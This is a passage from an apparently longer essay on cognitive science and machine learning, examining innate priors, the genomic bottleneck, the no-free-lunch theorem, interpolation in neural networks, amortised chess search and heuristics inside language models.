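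The first step of their three-step argument is that learning by trial and error requires a standard of error, and no single standard matches reproductive success in every domain. Suppose an ancestral human learned that sex produces children and so pursued it at every opportunity, including with relatives. Inbreeding would then reduce their reproductive success. If the same person then learned to avoid sex with relatives and began avoiding relatives in every other way too, they would stop helping their family, which would also reduce their reproductive success. Samuels replies that a general reasoner could inherit the knowledge of what counts as a mistake in each domain.

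The next step is that some important relationships are invisible within one lifetime. According to a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964, natural selection favours helping a relative when

*C* < *rB*

where *C* is the cost to the helper and *B* the benefit to the relative, both measured in reproductive success, and *r* is how closely the two are related (½ for full siblings). If helping her brother brings him a benefit of 10, a woman should do it at any cost below 5. Selection should also have shaped their mother to encourage it at any cost below 10, and the brother to encourage it at any cost below 20. The woman never sees a result that tells her whether she helped too much, and her family's advice is biased. Natural selection can find the rule because it compares outcomes over thousands of generations. Samuels accepts this for the sake of argument, but a general reasoner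 could inherit Hamilton's rule as a piece of knowledge.

Finally, Cosmides and Tooby appeal to combinatorial explosion. A system with no information about what is relevant, like the planner in the unfamiliar kitchen, faces far more alternatives than it has time to consider. Samuels answers that inherited knowledge can rule out most of them, whatever kind of mechanism uses it.

Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who popularized the idea of mental modules, also rejected the conclusion. He thought perception and language were modular but reasoning was not, and he had proposed an early version of the library picture in 1968. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), he argued that the function of cognition is to reach true beliefs, which would give it one standard of success in every domain. He took facts that nobody could learn in a lifetime as evidence for inherited knowledge, but such knowledge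 need not come in modules. Combinatorial explosion worried him much more. People can bring anything they know to bear on any problem, which a set of isolated modules can't do, and Fodor concluded that nobody yet knew how the mind manages it.

Samuels's reply succeeds but concedes most of premise 2, because a mind with a well-stocked library has inherited a great deal. The reply matters more for machines, because engineers can copy a body of knowledge into a general system, whereas they might have to build thousands of specialised mechanisms one by one. The distinction between knowledge and mechanisms may be less sharp than this suggests. *Modularity in Cognition*, a later defence of modules, argues that critics have missed the central idea that parts of the mind are specialised for particular functions. According to *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, domain-specific features may often be impossible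 to separate from domain-general ones.

The argument also applies poorly to household tasks such as making coffee. It concerns reproductive success, which nobody can observe in time to learn from, but a person who forgets to fill the kettle finds out within minutes. The person who wants the coffee sets the machine's standard of success. Cosmides and Tooby give snakes as an example of a danger people need not experience to fear, but a parent can explain even that danger to a child. Their case is strongest for motivations, such as whom to help and whom to desire, most of which a household robot doesn't need.

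### What infants already know

Experiments with babies give more direct evidence of what people start with. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and her colleagues argue that humans have a few systems of "core knowledge" that appear very early and guide later learning. *Core systems in human cognition* (Kinzler and Spelke, 2007) describes four of these systems.

| System | What infants represent | Characteristic limit |
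|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things hold together, move on unbroken paths and affect each other only by touching | About three objects at a time |
| Agents | People and animals act efficiently towards goals and respond to one another | Does not extend to inanimate objects |
| Number | Groups have approximate sizes, which infants can add and subtract | Two groups must differ by a large enough ratio |
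| Space | Surfaces around them have distances, angles and left-right relations | Ignores colour, smell and the layout of movable objects |

Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, now counts six, having separated places from geometry and added a system for social beings.

A 1983 experiment by Philip Kellman and Spelke shows how researchers study babies too young to answer questions. They repeatedly showed four-month-olds a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block, until the babies lost interest. Then they removed the block and showed the babies, on alternate trials, one complete rod or two short rods with a gap between them. Babies tend to look longer at things that seem new to them, so longer looking at the two short rods would suggest that they had assumed the partly hidden rod was whole.

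When the original rod had been stationary, the babies looked equally long at the complete rod and the broken one. When its ends had moved back and forth together, they treated the complete rod as familiar and the broken one as new. They had used the shared movement to infer a part of the rod they couldn't see. An adult would also have relied on the matching colour and alignment of the two ends, but the babies didn't.

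Four-month-olds have had time to learn something about objects, so this experiment alone cannot show that the assumption is inborn. Better evidence comes from newborns, who also perceive a partly hidden rod as whole if it moves in rapid jumps. Newly hatched chicks show similar abilities, and rats that Eleanor Gibson and her colleagues raised in darkness avoided an apparent drop the first time they saw one. The standard experiment on agents uses older children. *The Development of Infants’ Use of Novel Verbal Information* describes a version in which 12-month-olds repeatedly watched a woman reach for a teddy bear and ignore a ball. After the toys swapped places, the infants looked longer when she reached for the ball, as though they expected her to still want the bear. They may have learned this expectation, since they had already spent a year watching people reach for things.

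Core knowledge includes very little about specific kinds of everyday objects, such as those in a kitchen. Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed ten-month-olds a toy duck and a shoe that came out from behind a screen one at a time. When the screen came down, the babies were no more surprised to find one object than two. Kinzler and Spelke report that five-month-olds have no separate system for reasoning about food, animals or tools. A baby expects a cup to be solid and to stay in one piece, but has to learn what a cup is for. The inherited part seems to consist of assumptions that hold nearly everywhere, which is why some designers of AI tests build their puzzles from them. A machine could learn such general assumptions from video of almost anything.

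### Hiding the clues in a video game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much such assumptions help an adult with a new task. They built a simple game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then redrew it in ways that hid particular clues these assumptions rely on, but kept the layout and the shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version, with no explanation of the goal.

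| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space has the same sort of texture as platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading appearances, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with textured space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
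| Plain blocks, with decoy blocks everywhere else | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

Knowing what a key or a spike is saved people a couple of minutes. Two broader assumptions helped more, that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things which look alike behave alike. When every visual clue was hidden, people wandered almost at random, and many gave up. The researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25 to keep them playing, so the 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty.

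The full game was too hard for the learning programs of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested one on a smaller game. The program learned by trial and reward, with an added incentive to explore. People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 with unfamiliar graphics, while the program needed about 4 million either way. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the walkable surfaces made no significant difference to the program, which suggests that the altered graphics weren't simply harder to process. But it took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked similar. The program used a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns in every part of an image, so its design already included a version of the assumption that similar things look alike.

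The study is good evidence that priors make people fast. But the players were adults who had used keys, climbed ladders and probably played similar games, so it can't show which priors they were born with. Dubey and colleagues also tested a version of the game with the screen turned on its side, so that things fell sideways, and another with the arrow keys reversed. Each change raised the average time to about three minutes. An expectation about gravity might be partly inborn, while one about arrow keys must be learned, so the size of the slowdown doesn't show whether a prior is inherited.

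Dubey and colleagues point out that the priors that mattered most are also the ones infants acquire first. Babies have a basic notion of objects by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but don't quickly recognise particular objects until 18 to 24 months. This order fits Spelke's account, but it would also fit a learner that picks up the most widely useful regularities first, and the list is too short for the order to prove much.

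Priors can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess and went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program moving at random found hidden rewards and scored almost four times as much.

### Fitting a brain into a genome

Whatever people inherit has to fit in their DNA, which puts a limit on premise 2. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) compares the size of the genome with that of a full wiring diagram of the brain.

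The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. There are four possible letters, so each carries two bits, which makes 6 × 10⁹ bits, or a little under one gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. To specify where one connection goes, the genome would have to pick out one neuron among 10¹¹, which takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits. The whole diagram would therefore need

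10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. A worm called *C. elegans* has no such problem. Its 302 neurons allow only about 90,000 possible connections, and its genome holds about 200 million bits.

Human genes must encode rules for growing a brain, such as "connect to your nearest neighbours", that apply in many places. Zador still believes that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch, and young deer mice dig their own species' type of burrow even when a mother of another species raises them. An animal that performs at 98 per cent of its adult level from birth will usually out-reproduce one that starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. Zador accepts that people spend unusually long learning, so evidence from spiders may be a poor guide to human skills such as cooking.

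The bottleneck also leaves room for a lot of specialised machinery. Elsewhere, Tooby and Cosmides compared the mind to a program with millions of lines of code. At 40 characters a line, two million lines would take up 80 megabytes, about a tenth of the genome's capacity, though the genome also has to specify the rest of the body.

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a short code can produce an artificial neural network that works before it has learned anything. Such networks store what they learn as numerical weights on the connections between simple units. The researchers gave each unit a short label made of ones and zeros. A much smaller network, which represented the genome, took the labels of two units and produced the weight of the connection between them. The researchers repeatedly trained the large network on a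 task for a while, adjusted the small one to reproduce its weights, and rebuilt the large network from the small one.

A network of 636,010 numbers correctly identified 98 per cent of handwritten digits after ordinary training, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. A "genome" of 1,973 numbers, 322 times smaller, generated a network that scored 94 per cent with no further training, and a genome of 613 numbers still gave 79 per cent. On small colour photographs of things such as cats and aeroplanes, 92-fold compression gave 76 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for the fully trained network. In the video game BeamRider, performance remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

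Those ratios are large, but the brain's is more than a hundred times larger. The method also writes what the trained network has learned back into the genome, an advantage that evolution lacks and that Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge is biologically unrealistic. Pre-wiring gave the photograph networks a head start, but they then improved at the same rate as the others. A network pre-wired for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a blank one, as if it had to unlearn the digits first.

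More general features transferred better. The first two layers of an image network pick up simple visual patterns. When the researchers generated those layers from a genome trained on the photographs, the network learned to read house numbers faster than when they copied the same layers directly. Broad regularities, much like the ones in Spelke's list, seem to be the most useful things to pass through a bottleneck.

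### One learning method for the whole cortex

The opposing view is that people mainly inherit a powerful way of learning. The programmer and entrepreneur Jacob Cannell set it out in 2015 in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. He contrasts it with "evolved modularity", which he associates with evolutionary psychology and with research on heuristics and biases. If he is right, adults' specialised abilities come mostly from one learning method applied to different data.

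The evidence comes mainly from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, which then developed cells that respond to visual patterns. Blind people can learn to perceive shapes through a device that turns camera images into stimulation patterns on the tongue, and some blind people who navigate by echoes use their visual cortex to do it. Zador adds that the visual and auditory cortex are wired very similarly, and that neuroscientists have long suspected that the whole cortex repeats one basic circuit. Such a design would be useful if the genome is too small to contain a wiring diagram.

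In the discussion of *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a critic pointed out that particular brain regions handle particular tasks, in much the same pattern across people and even species. Cannell replied that the rewiring evidence was decisive against evolved modularity, "at least for the cortex". The shared pattern is consistent with his view, because nerves from the eyes reach the same area in nearly everyone, and that area would specialise in vision whatever its original abilities.

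But his qualification about the cortex is important, because Spelke thinks the way newborns and chicks handle moving objects is evidence of older structures beneath the cortex. The two accounts are compatible if those structures direct a baby's attention to objects and faces, and a general-purpose cortex then learns from what the baby attends to. In that case people inherit a few important priors and a general learner, which is a much weaker version of premise 2 than Cosmides and Tooby's.

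*A Decade Later* (2025), an anniversary post from Vast.ai, the company Cannell founded, presents the progress of trainable AI models since 2015 as support for his essay. That progress shows that general learning methods can acquire a wide range of skills, which is directly relevant to premise 5. But it's weak evidence about brains, which could have gained similar skills in another way.

### Gadgets and instructions

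In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people acquire some of their most distinctive mental mechanisms, including imitation and the ability to understand other minds, from other people during childhood, rather than inheriting them genetically or developing them alone. Children learn these mechanisms from their culture, just as they learn facts and customs. In her account, the genetic contribution is more modest and includes a tolerant temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and strong general abilities to learn and remember.

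Reading shows that a fast, specialised skill can be entirely learned. Skilled readers recognise words automatically, a particular region of the brain specialises in the task, and damage there can destroy the ability while leaving speech intact. Psychologists often offer these kinds of evidence for an inherited module, but writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so natural selection had little chance to produce a reading module. Whether imitation or mind-reading is also entirely learned is much more controversial, and experiments with newborns are evidence against extending the idea to basic knowledge of objects.

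If many human skills are gadgets of this sort, people must be unusually good at learning from each other, and that talent could itself be inherited. *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (Kumar, 2026) proposes that evolution biased people towards treating language as instructions to carry out. An adult can read the rules of a new board game once and play correctly, whereas macaques need many trials to learn a simple link between a signal and a response. In a 2005 experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, children copied pointless steps in an adult's demonstration, while chimpanzees skipped them and went for the reward.

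Kumar's best evidence that evolution can produce such a bias comes from dogs. They follow human pointing better than chimpanzees do, and puppies do better than wolf pups of a similar age. For people, the proposal is still mostly a set of predictions. For example, the bias should appear early in childhood, and briefly disrupting the prefrontal cortex while someone receives instructions should impair their performance on new tasks but not on practised ones. An obvious alternative, based on Heyes's account, is that children learn the bias because adults spend years rewarding them for doing as they're told.

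Even if Kumar is right, that does little to support the sceptic's view. Language models learn to follow instructions through instruction tuning, which is extra training on examples of instructions and good responses. Engineers can therefore add this ability after the main training, though evolution may have taken a very long time to produce it.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

People sometimes offer a mathematical result as proof that a general learner can't succeed. David Wolpert published the version for learning in 1996. Suppose a learner sees the correct outputs for some inputs and has to predict the outputs for the rest. There are finitely many inputs and outputs, no noise, and each prediction is simply right or wrong. For any two learners *A* and *B*, and any choice of training inputs,

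Σ error(*A*, *f*) = Σ error(*B*, *f*)

where the sum runs over every possible function *f* from inputs to outputs, and the error is the expected share of wrong predictions on unseen inputs. Averaged over all possible worlds with equal weight, every learner does equally well. Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem for search methods in 1997.

If a kitchen has four cupboards, and each either contains mugs or doesn't, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible kitchens. A guest opens three cupboards and finds mugs in all of them. Two of the 16 kitchens fit this, one with mugs in the last cupboard and one without, so predicting mugs or predicting no mugs is right in one kitchen and wrong in the other. The same is true whatever the first three cupboards contain, so every rule for predicting the last cupboard from the first three is right in 8 of the 16 kitchens.

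The theorem proves that a learner needs some assumption about the world to beat guessing. But it gives equal weight to every possible world, and nearly all of those worlds are chaotic. With 30 cupboards there are over a billion arrangements, and fewer than one in 1,000 of them has a description shorter than 20 bits, because there are too few short descriptions. Real kitchens are mostly orderly, since people keep mugs together. In an orderly world, a learner will beat guessing with an assumption as broad as "similar things go together", which isn't specific to kitchens.

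So the theorem doesn't show that useful assumptions must be narrow or that a learner must inherit them. A person or machine could learn them from earlier tasks. The theorem also doesn't show that a specialist beats a generalist in the real world, because it compares only their average performance across possible worlds, most of which don't exist.

### Are people generalists at all?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence isn't general. In their view, evolution tuned people for survival in the physical world, and people think of themselves as general because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, yet ordinary computers easily beat him. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that all humans are bad at chess, though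 Carlsen is much better than the rest.

They support the case for specialists with the no-free-lunch theorem and by arguing that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. The energy argument assumes that effort on one task doesn't help with the others, which is often false. In Shuvaev and colleagues' experiments, a network that had already learned to classify photographs needed about one pass through the house-number data, compared with about 20 for a network starting from scratch.

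The paper also reports an objection from Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. They say the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. They think the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of any of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, even if the brain would be universal without those limits.

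Both sides can be right, because one describes what a brain could do with unlimited resources and the other describes what it can do in a lifetime. Only the second matters for making coffee or running a shop. But Goldfeder and colleagues set an odd standard by counting all possible functions, most of which are useless and as chaotic as a random arrangement of 30 cupboards. They accept that people can quickly learn an impressive range of things. They count chess as a task that people can't learn to do at a high level, but people do learn to play it, even though no ancestor needed it to survive.

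If people are specialists, a machine can match them by covering the range of tasks they do in the one orderly world where they do them, which doesn't require unlimited generality. Goldfeder and colleagues expect machines to learn the necessary assumptions from large amounts of unlabelled data, without anyone writing them in or evolution supplying them.

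## Interpolation from experience in brains and neural networks

Experience helps only if a person or machine can apply it to cases that differ from every earlier one. According to premise 3, people do this by interpolating quickly, which machines cannot do.

A cook who knows that a 1-kilogram chicken takes 60 minutes to roast and a 2-kilogram one takes 100 can guess 80 minutes for a 1.5-kilogram chicken without knowing anything about heat. This is interpolation, because the new case falls between old ones. Guessing the time for a 6-kilogram turkey is extrapolation, because the turkey is heavier than anything the cook has roasted. Adding 40 minutes for each extra kilogram, as with the chickens, gives 260 minutes, which would probably leave the turkey dry.

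Researchers often make the distinction exact by using the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the past cases. A new case *x* counts as interpolation if

*x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the past cases, no weight *w* is negative and the weights add up to one. With a single feature, such as the weight of a bird, the hull is simply the range from the smallest case to the largest. The 1.5-kilogram chicken lies inside it, because 1.5 = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2, but no such average of 1 and 2 gives 6.

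### Direct fit

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, argue that brains and artificial neural networks both rely on interpolation. In what they call direct fit, a system with a vast number of adjustable connections learns from a vast number of examples through small adjustments that gradually fit its responses to them. It never works out the rule behind the examples. Hasson and his co-authors compare this to evolution, which fits animals to their surroundings without any plan.

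The researchers demonstrated the idea with a small network and a sine wave, a curve that repeats at regular intervals. The network had about 180,600 adjustable weights and learned from 10,000 points, all with *x* between −5 and 5. It predicted new points within that range as well as the true formula did, but its predictions outside the range were poor. The researchers then gave the same network 30,000 points from a curve that followed the sine wave in the middle but varied randomly on either side, out to −15 and 15. The network learned the whole curve, whereas a sine formula worked out from the middle section would have been wrong about the rest.

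If a system can't extrapolate, this matters less as its experience widens. FaceNet, a face-recognition network, learned from 200 million pictures of 8 million people and could then tell apart people it had never seen. By comparison, a typical person knows only about 5,000 faces.

Hasson and colleagues list five conditions for direct fit to work. The world must have a stable structure, and the examples must cover it densely and widely. The system also needs enough internal dimensions to represent what varies, a suitable training goal, and some pressure towards smooth solutions so that it doesn't just memorise the examples. Kitchens probably meet the first two conditions, because people arrange them in similar ways and an adult has seen hundreds of them.

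Direct fit is compatible with the success of take-the-best, whose advantage over flexible methods usually shrinks as data accumulate. A person could use take-the-best to compare two German cities and direct fit to recognise a mug.

The evidence that brains work by direct fit is still mostly indirect. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024) concludes from simulations that direct fit is a viable way of learning to see, which leaves open whether chicks learn that way. People also use explicit rules. A child who has learned to add in columns and carry the tens can add two 30-digit numbers, no matter how few long sums the child has seen.

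### Why almost every new case lies outside the hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, reject the idea that neural networks succeed by interpolating. They accept the convex-hull definition of interpolation and show that, with more than about 100 features, almost no new case counts as interpolation.

A new case can fall outside the range of past cases even when it has only two features and both are familiar. Suppose a cook has roasted a 1-kilogram bird at 180 degrees, a 2-kilogram bird at 180 and a 2-kilogram bird at 200. Plotted by weight and temperature, these cases form a triangle, and a 1-kilogram bird at 200 degrees lies outside it.

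The more features a new case has, the more likely it is to be unusual in at least one of them. Take 99 past cases and one new one from the same source, each with 100 unrelated features. On any one feature, the new case has a 2 per cent chance of being the highest or lowest of the hundred. The chance that it is extreme on none of them is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Interpolation is even less likely, because the new case must lie inside the convex hull of the past cases, which means it must not be extreme on any weighted combination of features. For points spread evenly through a ball with *d* dimensions, Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 that interpolation becomes likely only with more than about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* examples. For 100 dimensions, that is roughly 11 trillion.

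Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real pictures. They used a network trained on photographs to turn each picture into 512 numerical features, picked some of those features at random, and counted how many test pictures lay inside the hull of the training pictures.

| Pictures | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
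| Small colour photographs (CIFAR) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Networks recognise pictures outside the convex hull of their training data very well, so Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun conclude that being outside the hull is no sign that a network will fail.

### How the choice of features changes the answer

The same case can lie inside the hull under one description and outside it under another. Suppose someone has seen a tap handle at 0 degrees and at 90 degrees. A handle at 45 degrees is inside the hull if we describe it by its angle, since 45 is halfway between 0 and 90. If we instead use the position of the handle's tip, the two known cases are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their hull is the straight line between them, with its midpoint at (0.5, 0.5). The tip of the new handle is at about (0.71, 0.71), which is off that line because the tip moves along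 a curve.

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) uses a similar example with two neurons to argue that Balestriero and his co-authors looked at the wrong description. He trained networks to classify digits and small photographs, then used a second network to compress the activity of 128 units into a few numbers and reconstruct it. Eight numbers, or sometimes four, were enough to preserve the original accuracy. In this compressed description, most test pictures lay inside the hull of the training pictures.

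The two sets of results hardly conflict. With only ten features, Balestriero's team also found at least 90 per cent of test images inside the hull. The researchers still disagree about which description matters. According to *Over-parameterization* (2022), classifying images requires significant, though limited, extrapolation even with 64 features.

Bonnasse-Gahot also uses a more useful measure, the distance from a new case to the nearest training examples. Networks were more likely to classify closer cases correctly, and this relationship was stronger in the better networks. Closeness also fits the informal idea of interpolation better than the hull does. The hull test applies equally to people, whose eyes supply far more than 100 features, so if it proved that networks don't interpolate, it would prove the same about people.

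### How slow search becomes a quick response

Interpolation needs a stock of solved cases, and a machine with only general ability can produce these by solving problems slowly. Amortisation then turns the slow method into a fast one:

1. A slow method, such as search, works out good answers to many example problems.
2. A training program adjusts a neural network until its answers to those problems come close to the slow method's.
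3. Given a new problem, the network produces an answer in one pass, meaning one fixed run of calculations from input to output, with no search.

An early version of the idea used stored rules instead of a network. Soar is a general problem-solving program that Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom first built in 1982, according to *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019). *Emotions are Recognized Patterns of Cognitive Operations in Closed Control Loops* (2025) describes how Soar learns through a process called chunking. When Soar lacks the knowledge to choose or apply an action, it registers an impasse and opens a substate, a temporary workspace where it can plan, search its memories or try things in the outside world. Once it finds an action, chunking compiles the work into a new rule.

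Suppose a robot running Soar needs hot water and has no rule for getting it. It enters a substate, where it works out that filling the kettle and switching it on would help. Chunking then stores a rule such as "if the goal is hot water and there is an empty kettle, fill it", so the next time the robot acts at once. *Memory As A Monadic Control Construct In Problem-Solving* describes chunking as a kind of permanent caching and reports Newell's hypothesis that all long-term learning happens this way. A chunk applies only where its conditions hold, while a neural network can also respond to cases that resemble the ones it learned from.

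Chess provides the clearest example with a neural network. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million online games and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. Stockfish makes these estimates by searching through possible continuations, and it had 50 milliseconds for each move. At that rate, one processor would have needed about 24 years to produce all 15.3 billion estimates. The researchers then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. The network runs once for each legal move, usually about 30 times, and the program plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

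The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It couldn't have done this by memorising positions, because fewer than 15 per cent of the test positions had appeared in training, and most of those were openings. It was weaker against other programs, with a rating of 2299 in a tournament where its teacher, Stockfish, scored 2711. Under the standard rating formula, that gap means the network should score about 9 points in every 100 games against Stockfish.

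The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Several moves could all look certain to win, and with no memory of a plan it sometimes switched between them. Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose in such positions, so their player did use a little search. They describe the network as too slow for computer tournaments. It shows that a single pass can replace much of a search, but it did not make chess programs more efficient. The team behind the program Leela Chess Zero concentrated on playing strength in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024). Their networks outperformed those of Ruoss's team at a similar size, with less computation, thanks to adaptations specific to chess.

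Stockfish's estimates partly derive from human chess knowledge, so this network did not start from general ability alone. AlphaZero came closer to doing so because it learned by playing against itself. It used search to improve its choices and trained a network on the results, and the improved network then guided the next round of search. In the same tournament, AlphaZero's network for judging positions scored 1992 without search, and the full program scored 2470 with it. A general method had produced its own heuristics for chess, which, according to premise 5, a machine cannot do with acceptable resources. But chess is the kind of well-structured game that Roitblat contrasts with ordinary problems, and a computer can simulate it with very little computation.

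People can also supply the shortcuts by hand. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe AlexNot, a program that searches for the hidden rule in a grid puzzle without using a neural network. Hand-written pattern-matchers, based on the core knowledge that Spelke found in infants, select the rules it tries. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 test, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. In a contest, AlexNot combined with a neural network scored 31.53 per cent, more than either scored alone.

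### Heuristics inside language models

Many language models can solve short arithmetic problems, although they learn to predict text and nobody programmed them with arithmetic rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four such models do this. They gave a model a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced the activity of one part with its activity on a different problem such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the answer changed. By repeating this for different parts, they found that about 200 units in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5 per cent of the layer's units, accounted for most of the effect on the answer.

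Each of these units responds to a simple pattern. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Suppose, to simplify, that one unit raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those from 140 to 160, and a third raises those ending in 8. Only 158, the correct answer, is raised by all three. None of the units performs the subtraction, and each would be nearly useless alone.

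The researchers tested whether these patterns mattered by switching units off. Switching off every unit of one type lowered accuracy on the sums that type applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. In one model, switching off 25 relevant units per layer brought accuracy close to zero. Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". It resembles tallying more than take-the-best, because it adds up many weak cues, none of which decides the answer alone. When a model got a sum wrong, it usually had plenty of relevant heuristics, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly too weak.

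These findings concern answers a model gives immediately. A model that writes out its working or runs a program can use column subtraction as a child does. The four models also read a number such as 226 as a single unit of text, which makes it harder to work digit by digit. Nikankin's team accept that models which read one digit at a time might behave differently.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) extends the result, finding similar shortcuts when models compare measurements. If a model compares 2 kilometres with 1,500 metres, the cue "the larger number wins" gives the wrong answer, while "the larger unit wins" gives the right one. According to the paper, its methods give a simplified account of a model's behaviour and cannot identify the actual mechanism. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reviews evidence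 that models solve word problems by first forming an abstract representation of the operation and then computing the answer. If so, a bag of heuristics describes only part of the process.

### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Good predictions can come from heuristics or from a compact world model, and ordinary tests may not show which produced them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) designed a test to distinguish the two. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

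Isaac Newton's law of gravity explains such orbits by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them. If the network had learned something like this law, it should have needed very little extra training to predict the forces. After the researchers gave it that training, its predicted forces were badly wrong. They then used a program to find the formula that best matched its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. The program found five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a planet's mass and not on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

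Similarly, Vafa's team found that networks that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello often reconstructed the board wrongly, but the wrong board allowed the same next moves as the real one. The networks had kept enough information to predict legal moves and ignored the rest, much as a heuristic does.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace much of the orbit result to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 arbitrarily labelled bins, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. Liu's team supplied continuous coordinates instead, and added random noise during training so that the network learned to recover from small errors.

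Given 100 past positions, the new network still did not use Newton's approach. It represented the size and shape of each planet's ellipse almost perfectly, matching Johannes Kepler's earlier description of orbits. Given only the last two positions, it represented the forces instead, with an *R*² of about 0.999. The version with the longer history predicted better because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise.

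These results weaken the claim that such networks pick up only disconnected heuristics, since Kepler's ellipses are also a coherent model of orbits. But Liu and colleagues tested whether information about forces was present inside the network, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network would use such information in a new task, so a network could pass one test and fail the other. The assumption that made the difference was that the next position depends only on the recent past. This assumption is not specific to planets, so it is the kind of prior that a general learner could start with.

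### Where interpolation fails

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a chess network much like the one above and tested it on positions unlike any in its training. Some came from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row. Others had more pieces of one kind than a player starts with, such as three white queens or, at the most extreme, up to 15 white knights.

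| Positions | Legal moves | Matched Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56% | 94% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96% | 23% | 89% |
| Extra pieces of one kind | 97% | 30% | 43% |
| Extreme boards with many knights | 90% | 2% | 14% |

The network's moves were nearly always legal, even on boards that could hardly occur in a real game, but it chose good moves less reliably. The figures for how often it matched Stockfish's first choice exaggerate the decline, because an opening position usually has many reasonable moves. On puzzles with a single correct move, which are a fairer test, it found Stockfish's choice 70.5 per cent of the time with ordinary sets of pieces and 67.7 per cent with unusual ones. In full games of the variants, Mészáros and colleagues found that it was weaker than programs that search.

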